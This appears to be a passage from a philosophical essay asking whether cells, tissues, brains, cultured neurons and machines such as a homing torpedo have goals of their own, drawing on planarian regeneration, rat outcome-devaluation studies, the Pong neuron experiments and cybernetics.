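A later paper, *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles* (2025), explains that tadpoles can do this before metamorphosis and without thyroid hormone, which normally drives the change from tadpole to frog. It adds that earlier work left unclear how the animals detect a defect and what starts the remodelling. The "static" defects in its title suggest that tadpoles don't correct every abnormal face.

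A more flexible mechanistic account can explain the movements. Vandenberg and her colleagues proposed that each structure measures its position relative to nearby organs and adjusts it. For example, organs might release chemicals that become weaker with distance, and the tissue between them might grow or shrink until the signals balanced. The face would then settle into its normal layout without a stored picture of a face, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Static defects would be like a marble stuck in a dent in the side of the bowl.

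Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, draw on their "field theory" of goal-directed systems, in which larger structures guide the things inside them. Bourrat and Barron explain that a field is a physical structure spread out in space, with a value at each point, such as the concentration of a chemical. A field across a tadpole's head could guide the organs from many starting points, so the direction would come from something larger than any of the cells. Babcock and McShea connect agency more closely with control from inside. Levin and Resnik agree that fields are helpful but think cells still have to interpret a field in light of their past experience and preferred states.

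### Evidence for a stored target

Okasha suggested looking inside a system for a state that represents its goal and helps cause its behaviour. The best evidence for such a state in a group of cells comes from planarians, small flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a piece.

Levin's laboratory cut pieces from the middle of planarians and briefly treated them with a chemical that blocks the channels between neighbouring cells. Some pieces grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these two-headed worms in plain water, the middle pieces again grew two heads, though nobody had changed their genes. In 2017 the laboratory reported that some treated worms that had only one head and looked normal also produced two-headed worms when cut again. The researchers linked this to a lasting change in the pattern of voltage across the worms' tissues.

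Levin and Resnik call this pattern a memory of what the tissue should build if it is injured later. It meets much of Okasha's requirement, because it affects what the cells do and can differ from the worm's current body. A mechanist can describe it as a switch with more than one stable setting, one of which makes heads grow at both ends. That description explains how the memory works but doesn't show that there is no memory. It is still unclear whether saying that the pattern represents two heads explains anything more than saying that it causes them.

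Another experiment comes closer to Romeo's wall. When researchers put planarians in water containing barium, which interferes with the movement of potassium in and out of cells, the worms' heads degenerate. The worms then grow new heads that can tolerate barium, and only a handful of genes change their activity. Levin and Resnik regard this problem as completely new to planarians, so they think natural selection is unlikely to have supplied a specific solution. Chis Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, propose looking for cognition in how efficiently a living system searches a huge number of possibilities, and finding a few useful genes among thousands looks like an efficient search. But barium may resemble a more familiar stress that already turns on these genes, in which case the worms would have done hardly any searching.

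Levin and Resnik also argue from how little effort it takes to control tissues. In one experiment, treating a frog's leg wound for 24 hours led to about a year and a half of regrowth, without the researchers directing individual cells. This suggests that the tissue contains most of what it needs to grow a leg. But a large result from a small trigger isn't good evidence of a goal, since pressing a button on a washing machine also starts a long and complicated process. We also need to know what the tissue does when something gets in its way.

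The newts, tadpoles and planarians are also difficult to use against the organism-only view, because a defender can say that in each case the whole animal is building or repairing its own body, so any goal belongs to the animal. This reply is especially plausible for a piece of planarian, which can become a complete worm. Even Bourrat and Barron mention planarian tissue as an exception to their general view that tissues need careful reconnection. These experiments make it harder to say that goals need brains, but they don't clearly show that anything smaller than an organism has a goal. The neutrophil is better evidence that something smaller can have one.

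### How much a whole adds to its parts

Levin and Resnik say that wholes can pursue larger goals than their parts, but they don't say how to measure what the whole adds. Watson (2023) proposes a way to do this in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*. He asks whether the way a system is organised helps its parts do what they already tend to do, and leaves aside whether cells or animals are agents in any absolute sense.

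A ball tends to roll downhill, and a cell, let's suppose, tends to survive and divide. When parts affect one another, they can't always all do these things at once. Watson calls the result frustration. If every part makes only those changes that help it immediately, the system often gets stuck in a state where many parts are still frustrated. The comparison then works like this:

1. Choose a score for how well each part does what it tends to do.
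2. Let the parts settle down under their original organisation, and add up their scores.
3. Change the organisation, for example by changing how strongly the parts respond to one another, and let them settle again.
4. Add up the scores by the original standard.

If the total is now higher, the whole has become more of an agent relative to its parts. The comparison has to use the original standard, or a system could improve its result just by changing what counts as success.

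An invented example, not Watson's, shows why this is relevant to goals. Two units can each be up or down. A unit scores 1 if it agrees with the other and −1 if it doesn't. It also gains 0.5 if it is up and loses 0.5 if it is down.

| State | Unit A | Unit B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A up, B down | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 |
| Both up | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Suppose both units are down and only one can flip at a time. If A flips, its own score falls from 0.5 to −0.5, so it stays down. B stays down for the same reason. Both would score higher if both were up, but neither flips first.

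If an internal push adds 1.2 points to each unit's score for being up, A scores 0.5 for staying down and −0.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 for going up, so it flips. B then flips too, because this raises its score even without the push. The total goes from 1 to −2 and then to 3, not counting the push. The whole gains 2 points, but only because A flips despite a temporary loss.

Watson compares this to delayed gratification. The push has to suit the situation to count, since a random one would be as likely to make things worse as better. Watson says that, to that extent, the system contains knowledge about the world. In the example, the same push would be useless if being down earned the extra half point, because two units that were both down would stay there.

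He also explains how a system might acquire this knowledge without a designer. In his computer models, occasional shocks move a network into new states, and it settles again after each one. Connections between parts that often end up in matching states become stronger, which is a simple form of learning. Good arrangements tend to be easier to reach by chance, so the network settles into them more often and learns to favour them. It can even find good arrangements it has never reached before. This wouldn't work for the two units above, because from a random start they are equally likely to end up both down or both up.

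In a similar model, simple simulated people each try to maximise their own benefit. When they can change how much attention they pay to different relationships, their total benefit sometimes falls for a while, then rises above the level where it would otherwise have stayed. Watson thinks evolving networks of genes and communities of species can behave the same way.

For a body, the measure compares how well cells survive and reproduce as part of an organism with how well they would in a disorganised colony. Watson thinks they do better in an organism, since single-celled organisms don't normally form colonies of tens of trillions that live for decades on dry land. But neutrophils never divide, and the cells that form the outer layer of skin die in the process. In the two-unit example, A soon gets back more than it lost, but many body cells never do, so the cells benefit only in total.

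The result also depends on the tendencies we assign to the parts. Watson accepts that with different tendencies, the organism might have a different amount of agency or none. He also accepts that a rolling ball with momentum has a tiny amount of agency compared with one without it, because momentum can carry it over a bump to a lower place. We can therefore use his measure to work out how much an organisation adds, but not whether a cell has goals. To apply it, we first have to assume what the cell tends to do, and a defender of the organism-only view could accept that assumption without calling the tendency a goal.

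### Whether a tumour cell has a new goal

In cancer, a cell's behaviour conflicts with the body's needs. A tumour cell keeps dividing when the body's signals would normally stop it, and its descendants may spread until they kill the patient. It seems natural to say that the cell now works for itself rather than for the body, and also that the body has lost control of a part, as a driver loses control of a car when the accelerator sticks.

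The comparison to a stuck accelerator fits many of the known facts. In many tumours, a mutation leaves a protein called Ras switched on, so the cell constantly receives a signal to divide. This process doesn't involve pursuing a goal. Ana Soto and Carlos Sonnenschein, who count cells as minimal agents, have long argued that cells divide by default and that healthy tissue restrains them. On their view, a tumour cell doesn't need to acquire a tendency to divide.

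Levin thinks that a cell's goals shrink in scale when it becomes cancerous. In a healthy body, electrical and chemical connections let cells pursue large-scale goals together, such as maintaining an organ. A cell that loses these connections returns to the goals of a single-celled organism and treats the rest of the body as its environment. If he is right, restoring normal electrical conditions might suppress a tumour without repairing its genes.

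Brook Chernet and Levin tested the idea by giving tadpoles human cancer-causing genes, which produced tumour-like growths. In 2014 they reported that changing the voltage of cells far from the growths could make the growths less common. This is evidence against the view that a cell's mutations determine what it will do, but explaining it doesn't require goals. The researchers traced part of the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria make, and its influence on an enzyme that helps control genes.

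Ball argues for goals on practical grounds. He suggests that we may not get far towards a cure for cancer by treating a cancer cell as an object governed by its mutations, and that we might do better with a theory in which the cell is an agent that responds to its surroundings and aims to survive, replicate and develop. Research on mutations has done better than this suggests. Imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by one faulty gene, has turned chronic myeloid leukaemia from a usually fatal disease into one that most patients can live with for many years. Tumours do often become resistant to drugs, but natural selection among the cells explains much of this, because cells that happen to survive the drug leave more descendants.

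This selection can give tumour cells new functions. Suppose some cells have more of a protein that pumps a drug out. They survive treatment and pass this trait on, so pumping out the drug meets all four conditions for a selected effect. The pump then has a function that harms the patient. As with the heart, this doesn't show that the cell has a goal.

The best reason to attribute goals to tumour cells is that some of them crawl towards chemical signals, adjusting their direction much as neutrophils do. But healthy cells also do this, for example when they move in to close a wound. If steering is enough for a cell to have goals, the healthy cells already had them, and cancer has changed how those goals relate to the body's. Otherwise, it is hard to see why also escaping the body's control would give a cell goals.

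The longer a tumour cell's descendants survive, the harder it is to describe them as parts that have gone wrong. One contagious cancer of dogs began in a single animal thousands of years ago and spreads when living tumour cells pass from dog to dog during mating. These cells now live like a parasite, and it would be strange to describe them as parts that the first dog, long dead, has failed to control. A defender of the organism-only view can say that they have become organisms in their own right. But the lineage mainly gained a way to reach other dogs, and there was probably no moment when one of its cells gained a new kind of machinery for pursuing goals.

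### A cell's goals and the body's

A neutrophil and the person it belongs to can both have goals without contradiction, because the goals have different contents. Someone with a splinter may want to finish the washing-up and not know that a neutrophil is following a bacterium in their thumb. Quanta Magazine describes a view on which agency is the ability to set immediate goals and act on them. By that standard, the chase is probably not one of the person's goals. The rest of the body influences how many neutrophils leave the blood and where, but it doesn't determine which way this one turns next.

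According to weak teleology, goals are compatible with a complete physical explanation, and this view can be applied to whole bodies as well as to cells. On this view, a person's goals can still help explain what the body does even if its cells explain all of it. If the cells' role ruled out the person's goals, the molecules' role would rule out the cells in the same way. Levin and Watson (2025), in *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down*, stress that chemical, physical and electrical events carry out even the most impressive things that cells do together.

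A person's wish to stay alive doesn't give their neutrophils a goal, or vice versa, so we still need separate evidence for each. It helps to look for cases where the neutrophils' behavior harms the person. Mitochondria still make proteins with the chemical mark that neutrophils follow to find bacteria, as their bacterial ancestors did. After a serious injury, damaged cells release pieces of their mitochondria, which can attract neutrophils even where there are no bacteria. The neutrophils may then harm healthy tissue and make the patient worse.

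We could call this a malfunction, since past selection presumably favoured neutrophils for catching bacteria. But to predict where the neutrophils will go, we have to ask what they are following, not what would be good for the patient. Their goal, if they have one, is therefore different from the patient's. If a bacterium has a goal because it steers towards food while maintaining itself, there is a fairly good case that a neutrophil has one in the same weak sense, and the patient can still have the goal of getting better.

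## Brains

The brain seems a better candidate for having goals than a neutrophil does. A person's desire for a cup of tea depends more on their brain than on any other organ, and neuroscientists often write as if the brain itself had the desire. The article *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reviews a 2003 book in which the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker collected examples. Francis Crick wrote that the brain believes things, Colin Blakemore that it knows things, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions.

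Bennett and Hacker think all these sentences are examples of the mereological fallacy, the mistake of ascribing to a part what can only be true of the whole. On their view, the person believes, knows and decides, and the brain only makes this possible.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought it better to say that a man learns or feels pity with his soul than that his soul does. Their other main source is Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only a human being, and what behaves like one, can be said to see, be deaf or be conscious.

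In 1971 the philosopher Anthony Kenny used this remark against explanations that put a homunculus, or little man, in the head. If someone explains vision by saying that the brain looks at the image on the retina, we still need to know how the brain sees. If each answer is another viewer inside the last, the explanation never ends. Balderas Rosas explains in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (2014) that Kenny's "homunculus fallacy" covers any use of human predicates for things too unlike human beings, whether or not they are parts of one.

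Bennett and Hacker's argument is roughly:

1. Verbs such as "believe" and "want" get their meaning partly from the behaviour that entitles us to use them.
2. So it makes sense to say that something believes or wants only if it is the kind of thing that could behave in those ways.
3. A brain can't look under a sofa, answer a question or reach for a cup.
4. So it makes no sense to say that a brain believes or wants anything.

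An animal doesn't have to show what it wants at every moment, and a person can be in pain while keeping still. But Bennett and Hacker's argument depends more on behaviour than on parts and wholes. They accept that parts can share some properties of wholes, since a leg can hurt and a stomach can digest food. They also think it is a mistake to say that computers literally calculate, but they don't call this mistake mereological, because a computer isn't part of an animal.

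Bennett and Hacker blame Descartes for the way neuroscientists talk. As Schaal (2005) summarises their view in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain, yet their theories remain largely dualist, with the brain in the role that Descartes gave to an immaterial mind.

### Nonsense or false

Bennett and Hacker hold that no experiment could show that brains have beliefs, because a sentence must make sense before it can be true or false, and "the brain believes" does not make sense. They treat it like "the number seven is asleep". We don't know what it would be for a number to sleep, and it is no better to say that seven is awake. "This rat's brain weighs a kilogram", by contrast, makes sense even though it is false, because we know what would make it true.

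On the organism-only view, brains don't have goals, which sounds like something we could discover. Bennett and Hacker's argument would support this view only in an odd way, by implying that it makes no sense to ask whether brains have goals.

Bennett and Hacker's claim about meaning is also hard to defend, because scientists often give old words new uses, as they did when they extended "current" from rivers to wires. Balderas Rosas notes that Bennett and Hacker themselves accept that someone who ascribes a psychological property to a brain may be using the word in a derivative sense, by analogy, with an unrelated meaning or as a metaphor.

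They can fairly demand that nobody rely on a word's old meaning after adopting a new one. Smit and Hacker, in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, say that the mistake isn't strictly a fallacy, because it is a way of describing something and not an argument, but that it leads to bad arguments. For example, neighbouring points in the visual field correspond to neighbouring points in part of the visual cortex, and neuroscientists call this arrangement a map. It would be a mistake to infer that something in the brain must be reading the map, but a neuroscientist can use the word without making that inference.

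### Dennett's simpler subsystems

Daniel Dennett and the philosopher John Searle replied to Bennett and Hacker at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. According to a review of the published debate, *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), Dennett agreed that many neuroscientists had moved Descartes's mind into the brain. But he denied that a sharp line separates questions about concepts from questions about facts. He thought neuroscientists had discovered that parts of the brain do things very like guessing and deciding, and that this justified using those words for what the parts do.

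Dennett also had a good answer to Kenny's regress. A little man in the head explains nothing if he is as clever as the person. But a psychologist can divide the person's ability among several less clever subsystems, and keep dividing until a simple mechanism can do each job.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of working memory, which people use to do sums in their heads. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch divided it into a system that rehearses speech-like sounds, another that handles images and movement in space, and a "central executive" that coordinates the two. Psychologists later divided the first system into a store for sounds and a process that silently repeats them. The silent repetition explains why people usually remember lists of short words better than long ones, since short words take less time to repeat. The advantage disappears if people have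 to say "the, the, the" while they read the lists.

The store doesn't understand the words it holds, so the regress stops. Dennett thinks parts of the brain can still "sort of believe" things, as a small child can sort of believe her father is a doctor without knowing much about doctors. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child at least says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when asked where the doctor is. They ask what experiment could show that her prefrontal cortex sort of believes the cat is under the sofa.

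In such an experiment, researchers could look for a pattern of activity that starts when the cat runs under the sofa, lasts while it is out of sight, and leads the child to look there even if the cat has slipped away. This state would carry information, could be wrong and would help to cause behaviour, as beliefs do. But Bennett and Hacker could say that the researchers had only found out how the *child* believes that the cat is under the sofa. The experiment wouldn't decide between the two descriptions.

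The same difficulty arises with patients whose surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw only to a patient's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene only to his right. His left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

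Gazzaniga's explanation is that the left hemisphere didn't know about the snow and made up a reason. Bennett and Hacker object that saying what a hemisphere knows adds nothing to the facts about the surgery and what each side does. They are right that those facts predict the result. But it is also unclear what the *patient* knew, because he chose the shovel because of the snow and sincerely gave another reason. Our usual words for whole people don't fit this case, so "each half sort of knew something" is a useful summary of it.

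Dennett's method works for explaining minds, and it gives researchers a reason to use psychological words for parts of the brain, but it doesn't show that those parts have goals. The explanation requires only that each subsystem have a function in Cummins's sense, and it would be just as good if all talk of what the subsystem believes or wants were shorthand.

### Searle on having a mental state

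Searle argued that Bennett and Hacker confuse the rules for ascribing mental states with what it is to have one. We learn from other people's groans that they are in pain, but pain isn't groaning. He also held that the brain causes conscious states and that these states occur in the brain, much as digestion occurs in the stomach.

Bennett and Hacker agree that evidence for pain is different from pain, and say they never denied it. They do deny that deciding happens in the brain. If you ask someone where she decided to get married, she might answer "in Paris", but not "in my prefrontal lobes".

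That reply proves little, since people can answer such questions without knowing any neuroscience. Their other reply is better. Even if the brain causes a person's wanting, and the wanting happens there, it doesn't follow that the brain does the wanting. An aeroplane's engines make it fly, but we say that the aeroplane flies, not that the engines do.

Searle also described human beings as embodied brains. Bennett and Hacker point out that he would then be about seven inches tall and weigh three pounds. If the "I" that wants breakfast is also six feet tall, it isn't a brain.

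But Searle is right that whether a completely paralysed patient wants the light off depends on what is going on in her, not on our rules for using the word "want".

### Figdor's literal reading

In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor goes further than Dennett. She argues that when biologists say that a neuron prefers something or a fruit fly decides, the verbs have the same meaning as when applied to people, and the sentences can be literally true. She rejects the views that such sentences are nonsense, are metaphors or describe some weaker property. One of her main reasons is that scientists have found that the same mathematical models fit both humans and much simpler systems.

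Her examples include the drift-diffusion model of decisions. Suppose someone has to say whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. The model keeps a running total of the evidence. The total starts at 0 and changes at an average rate *v*, with random noise of strength *s*, until it reaches *a*, when the person answers "right", or −*a*, when the person answers "left". If the dots are moving right, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−2*va*/*s*²)). When *v*, *a* and *s* all equal 1, this is about 88%. Doubling *a* raises it to about 98%, but the decision takes about two and a half times as long on average.

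In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues at Oxford reported that fruit flies choosing between two strengths of a smell also take longer and make more mistakes when the two are more alike. If flies gather evidence much as we do, our reluctance to say that they decide may be only habit. This is a problem for Bennett and Hacker's approach, because Figdor can say what evidence would justify extending the word.

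But two things can fit the same equation without having the same psychological property. The drift-diffusion equation also describes a speck of dust drifting in water until it touches one side of a tank, and the speck isn't deciding anything.

The argument is weaker still for neurons, which unlike flies are parts of animals. When monkeys judge moving dots, the firing of some neurons in the parietal cortex rises towards a threshold, as the model predicts. Yet when Leor Katz and colleagues silenced this area in 2016, the monkeys' decisions hardly changed. When neuroscientists say that a neuron "prefers" vertical lines, they usually mean that it fires most when a vertical line appears in a certain part of the visual field; the neuron doesn't do anything to get more vertical lines.

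A growing neuron is a better candidate for having a goal, because the tip of its fibre follows chemical signals. In 1987 William Harris, Christine Holt and Friedrich Bonhoeffer filmed nerve fibres growing from the eyes of frog embryos. Even fibres they had cut from their cell bodies continued to their usual target in the brain. If a neutrophil has a goal in the weak sense, a growing neuron may have one too. But its goal would be to reach a certain place in the brain, which isn't something the tadpole wants.

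### Whether a rat wants the food

Experiments can show whether an animal's behaviour depends on a goal and which parts of its brain this requires, though they can't settle how we should use the word "want". A rat that presses a lever and gets food might press because it wants the food, or it might press out of habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the action whatever the result.

Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses to separate these cases. A goal-directed action should depend on whether the animal currently wants the outcome and on whether the action produces it. Okasha thinks the second criterion is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a desire without being able to learn what causes what.

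Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the first criterion in 1981 with a method called outcome devaluation:

1. A rat learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. It also received another kind that didn't depend on pressing.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers gave some rats injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the first kind of pellet. Other rats had the injections after eating the second kind. The rats came to reject whichever food had made them ill.
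3. The researchers gave the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

The lever no longer produced pellets, so the rats couldn't learn from the taste that pressing now brought something unpleasant. They had to combine two things they had learned separately: that pressing produced this food, and that this food was now disgusting. Rats that had come to dislike the food they had worked for pressed less than rats that had come to dislike their other food. Both groups had felt sick, so sickness alone didn't explain the difference.

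In 1982 Adams found that the amount of training could matter. After the devaluation, rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less, but rats that had earned it with 500 kept pressing, even though they also rejected the food. So two rats can press a lever in the same way, one to get the food and the other out of habit, and observers can only tell them apart once the food loses its value.

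Bernard Balleine, Henry Yin, Simon Killcross and others later used this method to compare rats with damage to different brain regions. In a common version, a rat learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution. It can then have as much as it likes of one of them for about an hour. Afterwards, a healthy rat mostly presses the lever for the other.

| Damaged region | When the damage occurs | Effect on pressing |
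|---|---|---|
| Prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain | Before training | The rat no longer presses less for the devalued food |
| Prelimbic cortex | After training | The rat still presses less for the devalued food |
| Back part of the dorsomedial striatum, deep in the brain | Before or after training | The rat no longer presses less for the devalued food |
| Infralimbic cortex or dorsolateral striatum | Before training | The rat presses less for the devalued food even after long training that would normally produce a habit |

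Rats whose lever pressing is insensitive to devaluation still generally eat less of the devalued food when they can choose freely between the foods. They can tell the foods apart and want one of them less, but this no longer affects which lever they press.

### Where a goal is and who has it

The results suggest that the back of the dorsomedial striatum belongs to a circuit that represents what pressing will bring. They don't show that the goal is stored in that one place, because a behavior can depend on a region that doesn't store its goal. The prelimbic cortex is a reason for caution about such inferences, since a rat needs it to learn this kind of goal-directed action but not to perform it later.

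Even if further experiments found the representation in the striatum, it wouldn't follow that the striatum had the goal. A shopping list represents milk and helps determine what its owner buys, but it doesn't want milk. In the experiments, the food loses its value because the whole rat has been sick or has eaten its fill, and the representation leads to food only through the rat's eyes, paws and mouth. The rat is therefore a better candidate for wanting the food than any region of its brain.

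If a rat wants a pellet, adding that its brain wants the pellet too explains nothing more, even though the whole brain receives the hunger signals and controls the paws. No experiment could distinguish the rat's desire from its brain's.

This is a better reason than Bennett and Hacker's for denying that brains have goals, because it doesn't require "the striatum wants sugar" to be meaningless. It also allows some parts of an animal to have goals. For example, a neutrophil senses and steers for itself, and what it pursues can differ from what the animal wants.

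### A brain without a body

Researchers have kept brains alive outside the body. In the 1960s Robert White and his colleagues in Cleveland removed monkeys' brains, supplied them with blood for hours and recorded continuing electrical activity. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's group at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had died four hours earlier. Many cells started working again, but the researchers found none of the coordinated electrical activity that goes with awareness, and the fluid contained a drug that suppresses nerve activity. We have no reason to ascribe goals to the pig brains, but the monkey brains are harder to judge.

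Bennett and Hacker hold that it makes no sense to say that a detached brain wants something, because it can't behave. But suppose a paralysed man can't move, and an implant turns his brain activity into text. He uses it to ask for the football results. As his organs fail, surgeons replace them with machines until only his brain is left, and the implant still produces sensible requests and answers to questions. It would be strange to say that his requests stopped making sense at some stage in the surgery. Wittgenstein's remark includes whatever behaves like a human being, and answering questions is surely behaviour.

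If the implant then broke, we could no longer find out what he wanted, but he could still want it. Searle distinguishes a desire from the evidence for it.

This case doesn't involve the mereological fallacy, because the brain is what remains of the man and is no longer part of a larger animal. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen would say that the organism has survived in a much reduced form. His answer is consistent with the view that only whole organisms have goals, but it counts the brain as a whole organism even though it fails Bourrat and Barron's relocation test, since it would soon die away from its pump. Others deny that a brain alone is an organism, and if they are right, something other than a whole organism can have goals. On either answer, the brain in a healthy man's head may still be only a part of what has goals.

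### Neurons that play Pong

Cultured neurons make a different test, because they may never have belonged to an animal with goals. In 2022 Brett Kagan, of the Melbourne company Cortical Labs, and his colleagues reported that they had connected living neurons to a simple version of the video game Pong. Each culture had roughly 800,000 cells, which came from mouse embryos or from human stem cells. The game worked like this:

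1. Electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that depended on where the ball was.
2. A computer recorded the activity of other areas of the culture and used it to move the paddle up or down.
3. When the paddle hit the ball, the cells received a brief, regular stimulus.
4. When it missed, they received irregular stimulation for four seconds.

The researchers were testing a theory that neurons change their activity to make their input more predictable. Over 20-minute sessions, the cultures that received this feedback kept the ball in play longer, and the improvement appeared within about five minutes. Cultures that received no feedback on hits and misses didn't improve in this way.

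The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience". In 2023 Fuat Balcı and a large group of scientists objected that the results didn't justify talk of sentience or intelligence. Kagan and his colleagues answered that they had defined sentience as responding to sensory input through adaptive internal processes, which doesn't require feelings. This definition makes their claim easier to defend, but most readers will take "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, and the experiment gives no evidence of that. Bennett and Hacker's warning applies here, since the word has been given a new meaning while people go on drawing the old conclusions from it.

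Kagan's group later found that cultures of neurons improved more at Pong than several standard machine-learning programs given the same small amount of practice. But in 2024 Vincent Strong, William Holderbaum and Yoshikatsu Hayashi connected a water-based gel to Pong, and the gel's accuracy also rose, by up to 10%. The stimulation moved charged particles through the gel, and their slow return left a trace of earlier play. So getting better at Pong isn't enough to show that something has a goal. The case for a goal is somewhat stronger for the neurons than for the gel, because the neurons' improvement depended on the feedback they received after a hit or a miss.

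Outcome devaluation suggests a more demanding test. After a culture had learned to play, researchers could disconnect the game and repeatedly follow the regular stimulus with the irregular one. They could then reconnect the game without feedback. If the culture hit the ball less often than one that had received the same stimuli unpaired, this would be some evidence that it had been playing to get the regular stimulus. If it played as before, its play would look more like the habit of a rat that had earned food with 500 presses.

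Even a positive result wouldn't show that the culture had the goal of hitting the ball. On the researchers' own theory, the cells' activity tends towards predictable input, and hitting the ball is only the means of getting it in this game. Hitting the ball also doesn't help the cells survive, because the laboratory staff feed them regardless of how they play. The culture isn't part of an animal that could have the goal instead, so if the culture doesn't have it, the best candidates are the people who built the game and chose the feedback.

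## Whether a machine's goals are its own

In the Pong experiment, the researchers decided what counted as a hit. Somebody makes a similar decision about almost every machine. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because an engineer built it to control temperature and the owner set the dial. On the organism-only view, the goal therefore belongs to the engineer or the owner, and the thermostat only serves it. The founders of cybernetics disagreed, at least about machines that correct their own errors.

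### A torpedo that corrects its course

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between the current state and an intended one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) turned this idea into a classification of behaviour. They considered only what an observer can see from outside and ignored a thing's materials and inner workings.

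Their classification amounts to four questions:

1. Does the object supply the energy for what it does? A thrown stone doesn't, so its behaviour is passive.
2. If it does, can an observer interpret the behaviour as directed at a goal? A goal here is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to something else. Behaviour directed at a goal is purposeful.
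3. Do signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is going on? This is negative feedback, and they call behaviour "teleological" only if negative feedback controls it. A snake's strike is purposeful but too fast for correction.
4. Does the object head for where the goal is going to be? An amoeba just follows its target, whereas a cat runs towards the place the mouse will reach.

Many machines have no purpose by this standard. A clock's designer had a purpose, but its hands don't move towards a final position. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can just as well fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth and colleagues call a torpedo that seeks its target "intrinsically purposeful".

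Rosenblueth and colleagues found that machines and people can also fail in the same way. If a machine that follows a light turns too far each time it corrects itself, it swings more and more widely and misses. A patient with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, makes very similar movements when lifting a glass of water, and spills it. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control this kind of feedback.

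The question about energy seems to exclude the marble in the bowl, which has no power source. But *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) notes that Rosenblueth and Wiener revised the scheme in 1950 to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, and gave a compass needle as an example. It is hard to see how the revised scheme could exclude the marble.

"Intrinsically purposeful" also has an older meaning, which Nahas traces to Aristotle and Kant. In that sense, a knife has an extrinsic purpose because its maker or user gives it one, while an organism has an intrinsic purpose because its own activity is directed at its growth, survival and reproduction. Rosenblueth and colleagues meant only that the torpedo's behaviour is itself directed at a target. Its purpose could still be extrinsic in the older sense, and Nahas thinks the cyberneticians never clearly distinguished the two meanings.

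In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered towards the noise of ships' propellers. It could also steer towards the submarine that had fired it, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after launching it. The crews' purpose was to sink an enemy ship, but to predict where the torpedo would go, they had to think about what it was following. So if the torpedo had a goal, it wasn't simply the crew's goal.

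### The argument that the goal belongs to someone else

Several writers defend versions of the following argument:

1. A machine's purpose comes from its maker or user.
2. A machine doesn't produce or maintain itself.
3. A goal is a system's own only if it arises from the system's producing and maintaining itself.
4. So a machine's goals are extrinsic. They belong to the people who made it or use it.

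The philosopher Daniel Nicholson drew the contrast behind this argument in 2013. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) reports his view that a user or designer assigns the function of a hammer, thermostat or engine, whereas an organism's parts serve the system that keeps them working.

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that an algorithm always acts on behalf of a person or organisation, because people supply its instructions, its data and the computer it runs on. He thinks this is easy to miss in systems that learn from huge datasets, because their makers specify the task so indirectly. By contrast, nobody gives a cell its goal of staying alive.

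Soto and Sonnenschein also ask whether an AI system or its creator decides if the system's action succeeded. They think an organism sets its own standard of success, because it has to find food and avoid being eaten. They also cite the eighteenth-century anatomist Xavier Bichat, who observed that illness occurs among living things but not among rocks or planets.

Nahas concentrates on the functions of artefacts. In his account, when we state something's function, we explain why it takes part in a goal-directed activity by identifying what it contributes to an agent's goal. A screwdriver's maker meant it for turning screws, but when someone uses it to open a tin of paint, it contributes by lifting the lid. In both cases, we have to mention somebody's goal to say what the screwdriver is for.

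He concludes that extrinsic purpose can't be the only kind. If every purpose came from some further maker or user, there would be nobody to give the first one. That seems right, and it is a good objection to explaining organisms entirely by comparing them with tools. But it shows only that some things must have purposes of their own, not that all of them are organisms or that something people made can't be one of them.

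### Goals with an outside cause

The first premise is clearly true of hammers, which do nothing until someone picks them up. It is less clearly true of a machine that steers, because "comes from" could mean either that the maker caused the goal or that the goal still belongs to the maker.

People often get goals from others. A child may want to be a doctor because her parents brought her up to want it. Her goal came from her parents, and they share it, but it is also hers. If she later changed her mind, they might still want her to be a doctor.

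People can change the goals of bacteria more directly. In 2007 Shana Topp and Justin Gallivan altered *E. coli* so that it made the protein that removes phosphate from CheY only when theophylline was present. The altered cells followed theophylline, even though it is a drug they can't use as food. If an ordinary *E. coli* has the goal of reaching glucose, it would be odd to say that the altered cell's attraction to theophylline belongs to Topp and Gallivan. They wanted to show that they could redirect bacteria, which is a different goal from reaching the drug.

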